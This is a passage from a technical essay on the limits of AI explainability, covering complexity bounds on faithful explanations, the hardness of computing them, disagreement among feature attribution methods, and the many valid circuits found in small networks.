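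Goodness(*m*) = Σ π(*a* | *m*) *R*(*a*) − Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*).

Here *m* is the explanation, *a* is any action open to the listener, π is the probability that she will choose that action, with or without hearing *m*, and *R* is how well the action would turn out in the actual situation. On this account, an explanation that uses "because" must still name a real cause.

Suppose the refused applicant doesn't know whether the lender requires one qualification or both, and thinks the two are equally likely. The loan is worth 10 to her, and acquiring either qualification would cost her 3. If she acquires both, she is certain to get the loan and ends up with 4. If she acquires only one, she ends up with 7 if one is enough and −3 if it isn't, which averages 2. So without an explanation, she will try to acquire both. If the bank tells her that either would be enough, she acquires one and ends up with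 7, so the explanation is worth 3 to her. A letter that merely lists her low income and short history may leave her plans unchanged, in which case it is worth nothing to her, although she might find it satisfactory.

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker wants the listener to do well, but a bank may instead want to avoid a complaint. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an organisation can choose explanations that discourage people from questioning a decision, for example by giving a reason that sounds acceptable but stands in for a legally protected characteristic. Such an explanation may well satisfy people because the organisation chose it for that purpose.

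People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In the first of twelve studies in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked sixteen Yale graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The students then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Across the twelve studies, it was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. Many of us mistake seeing the parts of a zip move for knowing why they hold together.

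Explanations of AI models can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, feature attributions for individual predictions. The participants had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it. Working out a model's general behavior this way is hard because explanations of individual predictions can all be correct and still leave out how the inputs work together.

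Korman and Khemlani's *Explanatory Completeness* (2020) suggests that people look for a connected chain of causes when they judge whether an explanation is complete. In four experiments, participants read descriptions of causes and effects. Some formed a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C. Others had a gap, as when A causes X and B causes C. Participants tended to treat the connected descriptions as more complete. This is reasonable, since a gap often means something is missing, but a false explanation can be connected too. "You live in a risky area, people in risky areas often miss payments, and so we refused you" has no obvious gap, even if the program never used the applicant's address.

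However, people aren't satisfied by just any explanation. In Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 experiment with a music recommender, the seventeen participants understood the system better with fuller explanations and thought these were more worth the effort of reading. They found heavily oversimplified explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. Seventeen participants are too few to establish how large these effects are, but the results count against the idea that users always prefer the shortest answer.

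Automated scoring can also be too lenient. Researchers often have a language model write a short description of a feature inside a network, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature will be active. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found such scores can be high even for random structure. A description can therefore score well without revealing anything the network learnt.

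Lewis lists ways an explanation can go wrong, and a satisfied listener would notice only some of them. She can usually tell whether the explanation was new to her, whether it was about what she wanted to know, and whether she could follow it, but not whether it was false, whether the explainer had good reason to believe it, or whether it left one of her own mistakes uncorrected. She may notice that she has heard too little, but the illusion of explanatory depth makes her a poor judge of this. Lewis adds that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit at all, so it does nothing to offset the harm of saying something false.

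So a user's satisfaction is a poor reason to stop explaining, though it often makes sense to continue if she is dissatisfied. A better test is whether she can use the explanation to predict other decisions. The bank could ask the refused applicant what the lender would decide if her income stayed low but her credit history became long. If she says it would refuse her again, the letter hasn't told her what she needed to know, even if she is content with it. If she correctly predicts both that it would approve her and what it would decide if she had a high income and a short history, she understands why the lender refused her.

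## Whether a short explanation can match the model exactly

The two-input lender's rule fits on one line, and an applicant who knows it can predict every decision the lender will make. Nobody has a one-line rule that predicts every output of a large neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that a completely faithful explanation would often have to be the complete description of the model, and Rudin argued that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Two recent papers try to prove something similar, using a mathematical measure of how short a description can be.

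### Counting short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object or function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program would have to contain nearly the whole record.

Suppose a lender asks ten yes/no questions instead of two. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a lending rule has to approve or refuse each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, or bits, and the number of programs with at most 100 bits is

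1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1.

Each program computes at most one rule, so these programs cover fewer than one in 2⁹²³ of the possible rules. Almost no rule therefore has an exact description this short.

Some rules have short, exact descriptions. If *x* is the list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the Python expression "sum(x)>5" approves everyone with a majority of yeses. It has eight characters, or 64 bits. The length would be different in another programming language, but changing the language alters the complexity of every function by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That amount matters for a 64-bit rule but is negligible for a very complex model. More seriously, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if nobody has found a short description of a model, one may still exist.

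Even if a few mistakes are allowed, the typical rule has no short explanation. Rao (2025) gives a counting argument for this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. A given program will agree with a randomly chosen rule on about half of the 1,024 cases, and the chance that it agrees on at least three quarters of them is at most *e*⁻¹²⁸. Even among 2¹⁰¹ programs, the chance that any of them agrees on that many is less than one in 2⁸³. Rao states the result for explanations almost as long as the full table of decisions, which can't be right, since a program that stored nine tenths of a large table would be wrong about at most a tenth of it. His argument works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

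Trained models, however, differ from random rules. If a lender's past decisions followed a random rule, seeing 1,000 of the 1,024 cases would reveal nothing about the other 24. A model that does well on new cases must therefore contain the kind of regularity that, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, allows a shorter description. Very few of all possible functions have short exact explanations, but we can't infer from this how many of the functions that training produces have them.

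### The complexity gap

Rao's main theorem applies to any model, random or not. He treats an explanation as a second function *g*, meant to be simpler than the model *f*, and writes K for Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem is that

if K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. Suppose *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input. Then any program that computes *g* would also compute *f*, so the shortest program for *f* could not be longer than the shortest one for *g*. That contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

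An exact explanation therefore needs at least as many bits as the shortest program that behaves like the model. Rao takes this to mean that nobody can explain a model perfectly with "a simpler representation than the model itself". This is misleading if "the model" means a file of weights, because K(*f*), the length of that shortest program, can be much smaller than the file. A network that has learnt to take a majority vote of ten answers may have thousands of weights, but "sum(x)>5" describes its behaviour exactly.

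The shortest program that reproduces a network exactly may be far shorter than the network's weights, even for an impressive network. For example, some networks learn a board game only by playing against themselves, so their training needs no outside data. Running the training script again with the same random numbers and the same order of arithmetic produces the same weights. The script is therefore an exact description of the network, and it may be thousands of times shorter than the weights. However, reading it would give a player almost no insight into why the network made a particular move.

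The theorem is also weaker than it sounds because *g* may be wrong about only one input, however large the gap in complexity. For example, an application form might have a million yes/no questions, and the model might follow a one-line rule except for one patternless set of answers, where it does the opposite. An exact explanation has to specify that set of answers, which takes about a million bits. The one-line rule is about a million bits too short to be exact, but it will probably match the model for every actual applicant.

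The small network for which Gross and colleagues wrote compact proofs is a real case that falls in between. It has 16.8 million possible inputs and correctly picks the largest of four numbers for 99.92 per cent of them. The explanation "It outputs the largest number" is therefore wrong for about 13,000 inputs. Adding a list of these exceptions would make it exact. Each number takes 6 bits, so an entry with four inputs and one wrong answer takes 30 bits, and the whole list takes about 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes. There may be a shorter way to describe the exceptions, but the sentence and the list together are already an exact explanation.

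### Explanations that only have to work nearby

Rao also compares global explanations with local ones. Suppose a model gives each applicant a score that changes gradually with the applicant's circumstances. One way to describe the whole model is to divide the possible applicants into a grid of boxes and record a score for each box. If there are two inputs between 0 and 1, and the score changes no faster than the inputs do, 64 boxes are enough to give every score to within 0.1. With ten inputs, this method needs about a trillion.

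Rao's conclusion that the length of a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs holds for the grid, but not for every gradual function. If the score is the average of the ten inputs, the explanation fits on one line. Rao also offers a proof that short explanations must have large errors for every function of this type, but the proof fails for a model that gives everyone the same score.

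A much shorter explanation is enough near a single applicant. If her score is 0.6 and nobody similar to her can have a score more than 0.02 away from it, then "people like you score about 0.6" is accurate for all of them. Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger neighbourhoods too. His proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions with one value each, but it leaves out the space needed to store those values, so it doesn't show that the explanations stay short. A very local explanation can be short and accurate because it doesn't have to mention any reasons, so the applicant still doesn't know whether her income or her credit history is responsible for the 0.6.

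### Rao's trilemma

Rao uses the gap theorem to argue that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. People can only understand explanations up to a certain complexity. If nobody restricts what models can do, some models will exceed that complexity, and any explanation of them that people can understand will be wrong somewhere.

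The weak step in the argument is from "wrong somewhere" to "more than negligibly wrong". Rao's bound concerns the worst error on any single input. For a model that only approves or refuses, that error is the same whether the explanation is wrong about half of all applicants or one in a billion. A regulator therefore can't use the bound to work out how often explanations will be wrong.

Rao also assumes that more capable models are more complex, which need not be true. A program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. Its code might fill only a page or two, though it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to choose its first move. The trilemma does hold if "negligible error" means no error on any input and the law has to cover every possible model, but few regulators would ask for that much.

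### Good predictions need information

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Their theorem covers models that assign probabilities to outputs, as language models do. If the right output for an input *x* is *y*, the model's log-perplexity is −log *Q*(*y* | *x*), where *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *y* when the input is *x*. A lower log-perplexity means better performance. With logarithms to base 2, it is 3 bits if the model gave the right output a probability of 1/8, and 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1.

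They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's probabilities from it to any desired precision. For models that output probabilities, this means an exact match. They add that if one counted the network's internal values as part of its output, the theorem would also apply to explanations that leave no remainder.

They also need a measure of how complicated the model's task is. For this they use C(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output *y* when it receives the input *x*. The theorem is that

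E[−log *Q*(*Y* | *X*)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(*Y* | *X*)] + *c*.

Here E is the average over the inputs and correct outputs that the model encounters, ℓ is the length in bits of the explanation for a given input, and *c* is a constant that is the same for every model. Apart from the small terms, the log-perplexity and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the task.

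The proof uses an explanation to encode the right answer. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords and unlikely ones long codewords. An output with a probability of one in eight gets a codeword of about 3 bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword let us recover *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be much less than C(*y* | *x*), which is by definition the shortest possible. The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

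Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation. A complex task makes the right-hand side large, and good performance makes the log-perplexity small. The theorem applies to a completely faithful explanation, so the explanation would have to be long, which conflicts with people being able to understand it.

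They assume only that an explanation has to be fairly short for anyone to understand it. They don't define what else makes an explanation understandable, which researchers have never agreed on. To support their assumption, they calculate that a person reading English day and night at an average speed would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, takes up 28 billion bits even when heavily compressed, so reading its weights would take seven years. The theorem also rules out long explanations that are easy to understand because they are repetitive, as some texts are, such as "01" written a million times, because a repetitive text has a short equivalent.

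### What the inequality demands

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations for most uses of large models and explain only the parts that matter. The inequality supports this much less than it seems to, because C(*y* | *x*) can never be much larger than the output itself. A program can always produce *y* by containing a copy of it. For a loan decision, the output is a single yes or no, so the right-hand side is at most a constant and the inequality does not constrain the explanation.

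A chatbot's 500-word answer takes up about 20,000 bits. Under the inequality, a completely faithful explanation may have to be about as long, because it has to determine the answer word for word. Anyone who can read the answer can also read an explanation of that length. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. This also sets a minimum of about the length of the longest output, which is far less than the billions of bits in the weights.

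Uncertainty can weaken the demand further. Suppose the task is to predict a thousand fair coin tosses. The complexity of the right answer is about a thousand bits, and so is the log-perplexity of the best possible model, which gives every sequence the same probability. The one-line explanation "every sequence is equally likely" describes this model exactly. The model performs badly by Suzuki and Wang's measure, although no model could do better. Writing is somewhat similar, since there are usually many good ways to continue a sentence.

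They are aware of this problem and prove that the complexity of a task can exceed its unpredictability by any amount. In their example, the right output is always the same long string, which has no pattern. A good model has to contain the string, and so does any exact explanation of the model. The example is sound, but a model like this has no mechanism worth explaining, because it has just memorised the string.

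Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task such as conversation. If someone wrote a short program that conversed as well as a large language model, the four conditions would no longer conflict. They think this is unlikely, because computers wrote poorly before large models, but they call their view a hypothesis.

### Facts, mechanisms and long books

Even so, an exact explanation of a whole language model would probably be very long, because these models store so much information. Suppose a model has learnt a directory of a million ten-digit telephone numbers with no pattern. Each number takes about 33 bits, so an exact explanation needs about 33 million bits for the directory alone. The mechanism might take only one sentence to describe: the model finds the name and outputs the number stored with it. An engineer who wants to know how the model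 works doesn't need the numbers, while someone whose number the model gives out by mistake needs to know only about that entry.

Neither theorem distinguishes facts from mechanisms, because Kolmogorov complexity counts every bit alike. Total description length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to understand. Facts and mechanisms may also be hard to separate in a real network, which doesn't store its facts in a list.

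Suzuki and Wang's premise that people can't understand any very long explanation is also questionable. Hardly anyone has read all of a country's tax law, but a taxpayer can look up the sections that apply to her. A loan applicant could use a long explanation with a good index in the same way, provided she can understand the relevant part without the rest. She can with the two-input lender, but if every decision of a large network depended on millions of small interactions, the entry for one applicant could be as unreadable as the full explanation.

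A computer could help a person by searching the explanation or answering her questions from it. The explanation would be just as exact, but she would need some reason to trust the program that read it for her. The Alignment Research Center accepts this arrangement because it wants explanations mainly for computers to use.

### Finding an explanation can take too long

A short explanation may exist but take too much computation to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to answer a given question about them. Under this approach, a model is interpretable if a computer can produce explanations of it quickly, whether or not people find them easy to read.

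Researchers have focused mostly on finding two sets of inputs. The first is the smallest set that settles a decision whatever the other inputs are. If an applicant has a high income and a short credit history, her income alone settles the two-input lender's decision. The second is the smallest set that someone could change to reverse the decision. For a refused applicant, changing either input is enough.

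With ten yes/no inputs, a computer can find the smallest settling set by brute force. For each set of inputs, it holds those inputs fixed and tries every combination of the others, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 checks in total. A hundred inputs would require about 5 × 10⁴⁷ checks, far too many for any computer. The table below shows where researchers have found a much faster method and where they have proved the problem NP-hard.

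| Smallest set of inputs that… | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| would reverse the decision if changed | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| settles the decision | NP-hard | fast | NP-hard, and probably harder still |

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, and P is the class it can solve fast. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which means P ≠ NP.

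Finding the shortest exact explanation is hard even for decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and people regard small ones as easy to read. Anyone can follow an applicant's path through the tree and see why she was refused, but the path may include questions that made no difference. A computer can quickly remove unnecessary inputs until it can't remove any more, but the list that remains may not be the shortest possible.

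Combining simple models can also make explanation harder. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on each decision. It shows that finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is NP-hard even for an ensemble of two weighted sums. The proof uses the well-known puzzle of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. One weighted sum can check that a total is at least the target, and another that it is at most the target. If approval needs both votes, only totals equal to the target are approved, and finding one means solving the puzzle.

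Ensembles of a few decision trees are easier to explain exactly. The methods Bassan and colleagues describe take a number of steps that grows roughly as *m*ᵏ for *k* trees with *m* end points each. Three trees with a hundred end points each would need about a million steps, and ten such trees would need about 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

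Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a case in which explaining the whole model is easier than explaining one decision. They required the chosen inputs to settle the output with a probability of, say, 95 per cent, rather than with certainty. For a single decision by a decision tree, even finding a list with no unnecessary inputs is then NP-hard. When the probability is averaged over a fixed set of past cases, a computer can find such a list quickly for any model that itself runs quickly. It starts with all the inputs and keeps dropping the one that matters least, until dropping another would take the average probability below 95 per cent.

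The two-input lender shows why the difference arises. Suppose all four types of applicant are equally common, and take someone approved with a low income and a long credit history. Her chance of approval is three in four if we know nothing about her, but one in two if we know only that her income is low, so learning a true fact has made the approval harder to predict. Averaged over all applicants, learning another input can't make the decision harder to predict. For this lender, the average chance of matching the decision rises from 62.5 per cent with no inputs to 75 per cent with income and 100 per cent with both. A computer can therefore drop inputs one at a time without checking whether dropping several together would raise the average again.

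This doesn't make global explanation easy in general. The result is a list of the inputs that usually matter, with no rule for combining them, so it isn't exact. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) had considered the stricter version, in which the list must fully determine every decision. Bassan and colleagues note that such a list often includes nearly all the inputs, since it must contain any input that ever makes a difference. They also cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who have studied how hard it is to find circuits inside neural networks, as part of the evidence that explanation usually gets harder as models become more complex.

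### What the hardness results assume

Rao's gap theorem and Suzuki and Wang's inequality don't depend on any unproved assumption about computation. They concern how long an explanation has to be, no matter how much time is available to find it. Proofs that a problem is NP-hard are also unconditional, but the conclusion that no fast method can solve it depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, has already failed. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) describes it as a more quantitative version of P ≠ NP. It held that the hardest problems in NP require exponential time, not just that they lack a fast method. Its central case was 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of short conditions. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026)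 takes its title from the hypothesis's refutation.

None of the hardness results above assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they all stand, but the hypothesis did indirectly support one of them. Bassan, Amir and colleagues argue that the running time of any method for ensembles of trees must grow steeply as the number of trees increases. They assume that certain problems, called W[1]-hard, have no method whose running time grows only modestly with the size of the input once the number of trees is fixed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have guaranteed this, as *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Counting Hypergraph Motifs* (2026) notes for the counting versions of these problems. Its refutation removes that guarantee but does not show that the assumption is false.

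Hardness results of this type also concern the hardest cases for each kind of model, and a particular lender's model may be much easier to explain. Researchers already translate ensembles of trees into logical formulas and give them to general-purpose solvers, which often solve practical problems even though the worst cases are hard. An applicant also doesn't need the shortest explanation. If the bank gives her a list of four inputs that settled her case, the list is correct even if three would have been enough.

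## Whether a model has one correct explanation

Explanations of a single decision often differ without contradicting each other. For example, a bank and a consultant can give a refused applicant different lists of the inputs that determined the decision, and both lists can be correct. This doesn't show that the decision has no unique explanation, because uniqueness fails only when two explanations contradict each other and still pass the same tests. That is a greater problem for researchers who look for the algorithm inside a network, since many accounts that seem to exclude one another can pass their tests.

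### Dividing the blame for one refusal

The best-known rule for dividing the credit for a decision comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a team should share their joint earnings. He proposed having them join one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging each member's contribution over every possible order. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, treats a model's inputs as the team.

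The two-input lender refused an applicant with a low income and a short credit history, but it would approve someone with a high income and a long history. We can compare the two by replacing the second person's details with the applicant's one at a time. If income changes first, the lender still approves, because the long history is enough, and the change in history then causes the refusal. If history changes first, the change in income causes the refusal.

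| Order | Effect of income | Effect of credit history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income changes first | 0 | −1 |
| History changes first | −1 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley share) | −½ | −½ |

The same calculation gives −1 for income and 0 for credit history when the baseline is her neighbour, who differs from her only in having a high income. These values also add up to −1. SHAP often uses an average over many past applicants as the baseline instead of one person. If the four types of applicant are equally common, three quarters of them get loans, and each input's share of her refusal is −⅜.

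These figures don't conflict, because each belongs to a different comparison. Her two counterfactuals (a high income or a long history) don't conflict either, since both are true. The figure of −½ doesn't correspond to anything in the lender's program, because one input receives the full attribution in each order and the half appears only when the orders are averaged.

### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often see such apparent conflicts. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. Nearly all the interviewees thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable.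 They looked instead at the top inputs, their order, and the direction in which each pushed the decision.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants and one of 4,937 defendants with scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts new arrests. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to reverse each other's ranking of the inputs for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which has twenty inputs rather than seven. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

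Some of this disagreement appears even with a fully transparent model. Suppose a bank's score adds 3 points for every year of credit history and 1 point for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant has two years of history and an income of £30,000. The Gradient method measures how fast the score rises with each input, which gives 3 for history and 1 for income, so history ranks first. Gradient × Input multiplies those rates by the applicant's values, which gives 6 for history and 30 for income, so income ranks first. Both rankings are right, because Gradient measures how much one more unit of each input would add, while Gradient × Input measures how much each input contributed to her 36 points.

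On a weighted sum like this one, a third method, SmoothGrad, always matches Gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero always matches Gradient × Input. Krishna and colleagues found that the same two pairs agreed strongly on the COMPAS data, whichever model they explained, and that methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. So much of the disagreement they measured is probably between answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative only when the methods share a baseline, a way of altering the inputs and a measure of the output. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and there is little reason to expect them to agree. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for groups of inputs on which attributions agree, traces the remaining differences to how a method hides an input and how it credits inputs that act together.

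Some disagreement between explanations is just error. LIME relies on random samples, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning it on the same case changed its ranking of the inputs more than grouping people's ages into bands did. Banding had a large effect on SHAP's attributions. In the worst condition, they changed substantially in 94 per cent of cases with no change in the predicted class, although the ranking of the inputs barely changed.

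Rankings of inputs are less dependable when the explanation method changes. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME in a credit-risk experiment. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, whether the borrower owned a home outright, ranked only eleventh in SHAP. A bank that tells applicants only the main reason would give a different one depending on which method it used.

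Different models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, across 20 datasets, and found that 76.8 per cent of the pairs differed in at least one of their three most important inputs. This matters to an auditor because one model may rely on a person's sex while the other doesn't. But it isn't evidence against a unique explanation of either model, since two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons and each still have a definite reason.

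### One attribution, many models

The reverse problem, that different models can give the same attribution, is more serious for anyone who wants to act on one. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, and is 0 for someone with no income and 10 for an applicant who earns £40,000. With a baseline of no income, her income gets an attribution of 10, because attributions have to add up to the change in the score. It gets 10 whether the score is still rising at £40,000 or peaked at £35,000 and is falling, so she can't tell from the attribution whether a pay rise would help her.

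Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general failing of methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" here has its narrow technical sense, that the shares add up. "Linear" means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. Let *p* be her chance of being right about a model where it would, and *q* her chance of being right about a model where it wouldn't, each for the least favourable model of that kind. Then

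*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so she has no guarantee of doing better than the coin.

The proof uses the baseline, the person or people the applicant is compared with. An input's share depends partly on what the model does near the baseline, far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can alter the model there until the share takes any chosen value, without changing the model's behaviour near her. This requires a flexible model, such as a neural network, and inputs that take more than a few values. The proof doesn't work for a plain weighted sum, where attributions usually give the right answer.

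The worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested typical cases. In a family of one-input formulas with a single adjustable number, the input's share had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did better on images.

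Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times with altered inputs. For the pay rise, that means entering £41,000 and looking at the score. The theorem shows that a single attribution can fit models that behave in opposite ways, so an attribution can't uniquely describe a model, even when everyone agrees on how to compute it. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem to explain why attribution methods disagree, which is a different question.

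### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Explanations of a network's internals involve more claims than attributions do, so they can conflict in more ways. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data and their assumptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one passes the field's own tests.

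Researchers trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end works the same way. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, so it was small enough for the researchers to try every possibility.

One common approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when the rest is deleted, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated its neurons as logic gates, such as "both inputs are on" or "at least one is on", and fitted their activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

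The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test a match, the researcher runs the network on one input, copies the activation that is supposed to hold an intermediate result, and pastes it into a run on a different input. The output should then change as it would if she altered that intermediate result in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network.

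As the layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity, but they didn't fall significantly further beyond four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

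They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so the count shows only that the whole network has at least that many valid circuits if it has any.

### How many of them really conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations can be incompatible in this sense without contradicting each other. A circuit that passes their test can produce the outputs on its own, and more than one circuit can do this. Two such circuits contradict each other only if someone also claims that one of them is the only mechanism.

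*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and its output is on if either neuron is on. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. Preferring small circuits rules out the true description, which includes both neurons, and gives no reason to choose between A and B. But if a researcher switches off A in the whole network while the input is on, the output stays on because of B, so A alone can't be the entire mechanism. Switching off B instead rules out B alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

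Some of the logic-gate interpretations also conflict less than they appear to. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. In half of them, one neuron means "not both inputs are on", and in the other half it means "neither input is on". The list gives these two readings different activation thresholds. The neuron has three levels of activation, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are on. A logic gate has only two states, so the researcher has to place a threshold between two of the levels, and the neuron's meaning depends on where she places it. Reporting all three levels shows that both readings partially describe a neuron that tracks how many inputs are on.

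The search for algorithms has a different weakness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a perfect match between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations always exists if researchers may use any mapping between them, however complicated. In the paper's experiments, even networks that couldn't do the task had matches. A complicated enough mapping can perform the computation credited to the network, so a match is evidence only if the researcher limits the mappings in advance. Méloux and colleagues limited theirs to groups of neurons with thresholds and still found many matches.

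### Which neurons change an answer

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a part of the question small enough to answer completely. The interpretability company Goodfire had described a riddle about *The Lion King* that the language model Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz investigated whether the whole of such a group must be removed to change the answer, or whether removing a few of its neurons, or a different few, would have the same effect.

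The study used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, because 12 neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets and a computer can test them all. Each question had an intermediate step. For example, a question about the Eiffel Tower might have the answer "Paris" but first require working out "France". For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone (answer "France") into the run on the full question. In 28 of the 32 cases that three models from different companies could solve, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

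The smallest subset of the 12 neurons that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and often four or fewer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between modest and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. The study also tested the separate subsets only by measuring the model's relative preference for the two answers, without having it write out a reply.

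The same study points to a simpler account of this apparent failure of uniqueness. Adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted most of the variation between subsets. If six neurons each push the answer by 1, and the model changes its answer after a total push of 3, any three neurons are enough. There are then 20 smallest subsets, and some pairs of them share no neurons. If the model needs a push of 5, any two successful subsets overlap. The same list of six pushes explains both cases. There are many subsets because the researcher asked which neurons are enough, and that question has many right answers.

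Yavuz's other experiment shows how easily a group of neurons can pass the usual checks. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Someone who had used only the zeroing test might have reported a circuit for knowledge of capitals.

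### Different connections, same computation

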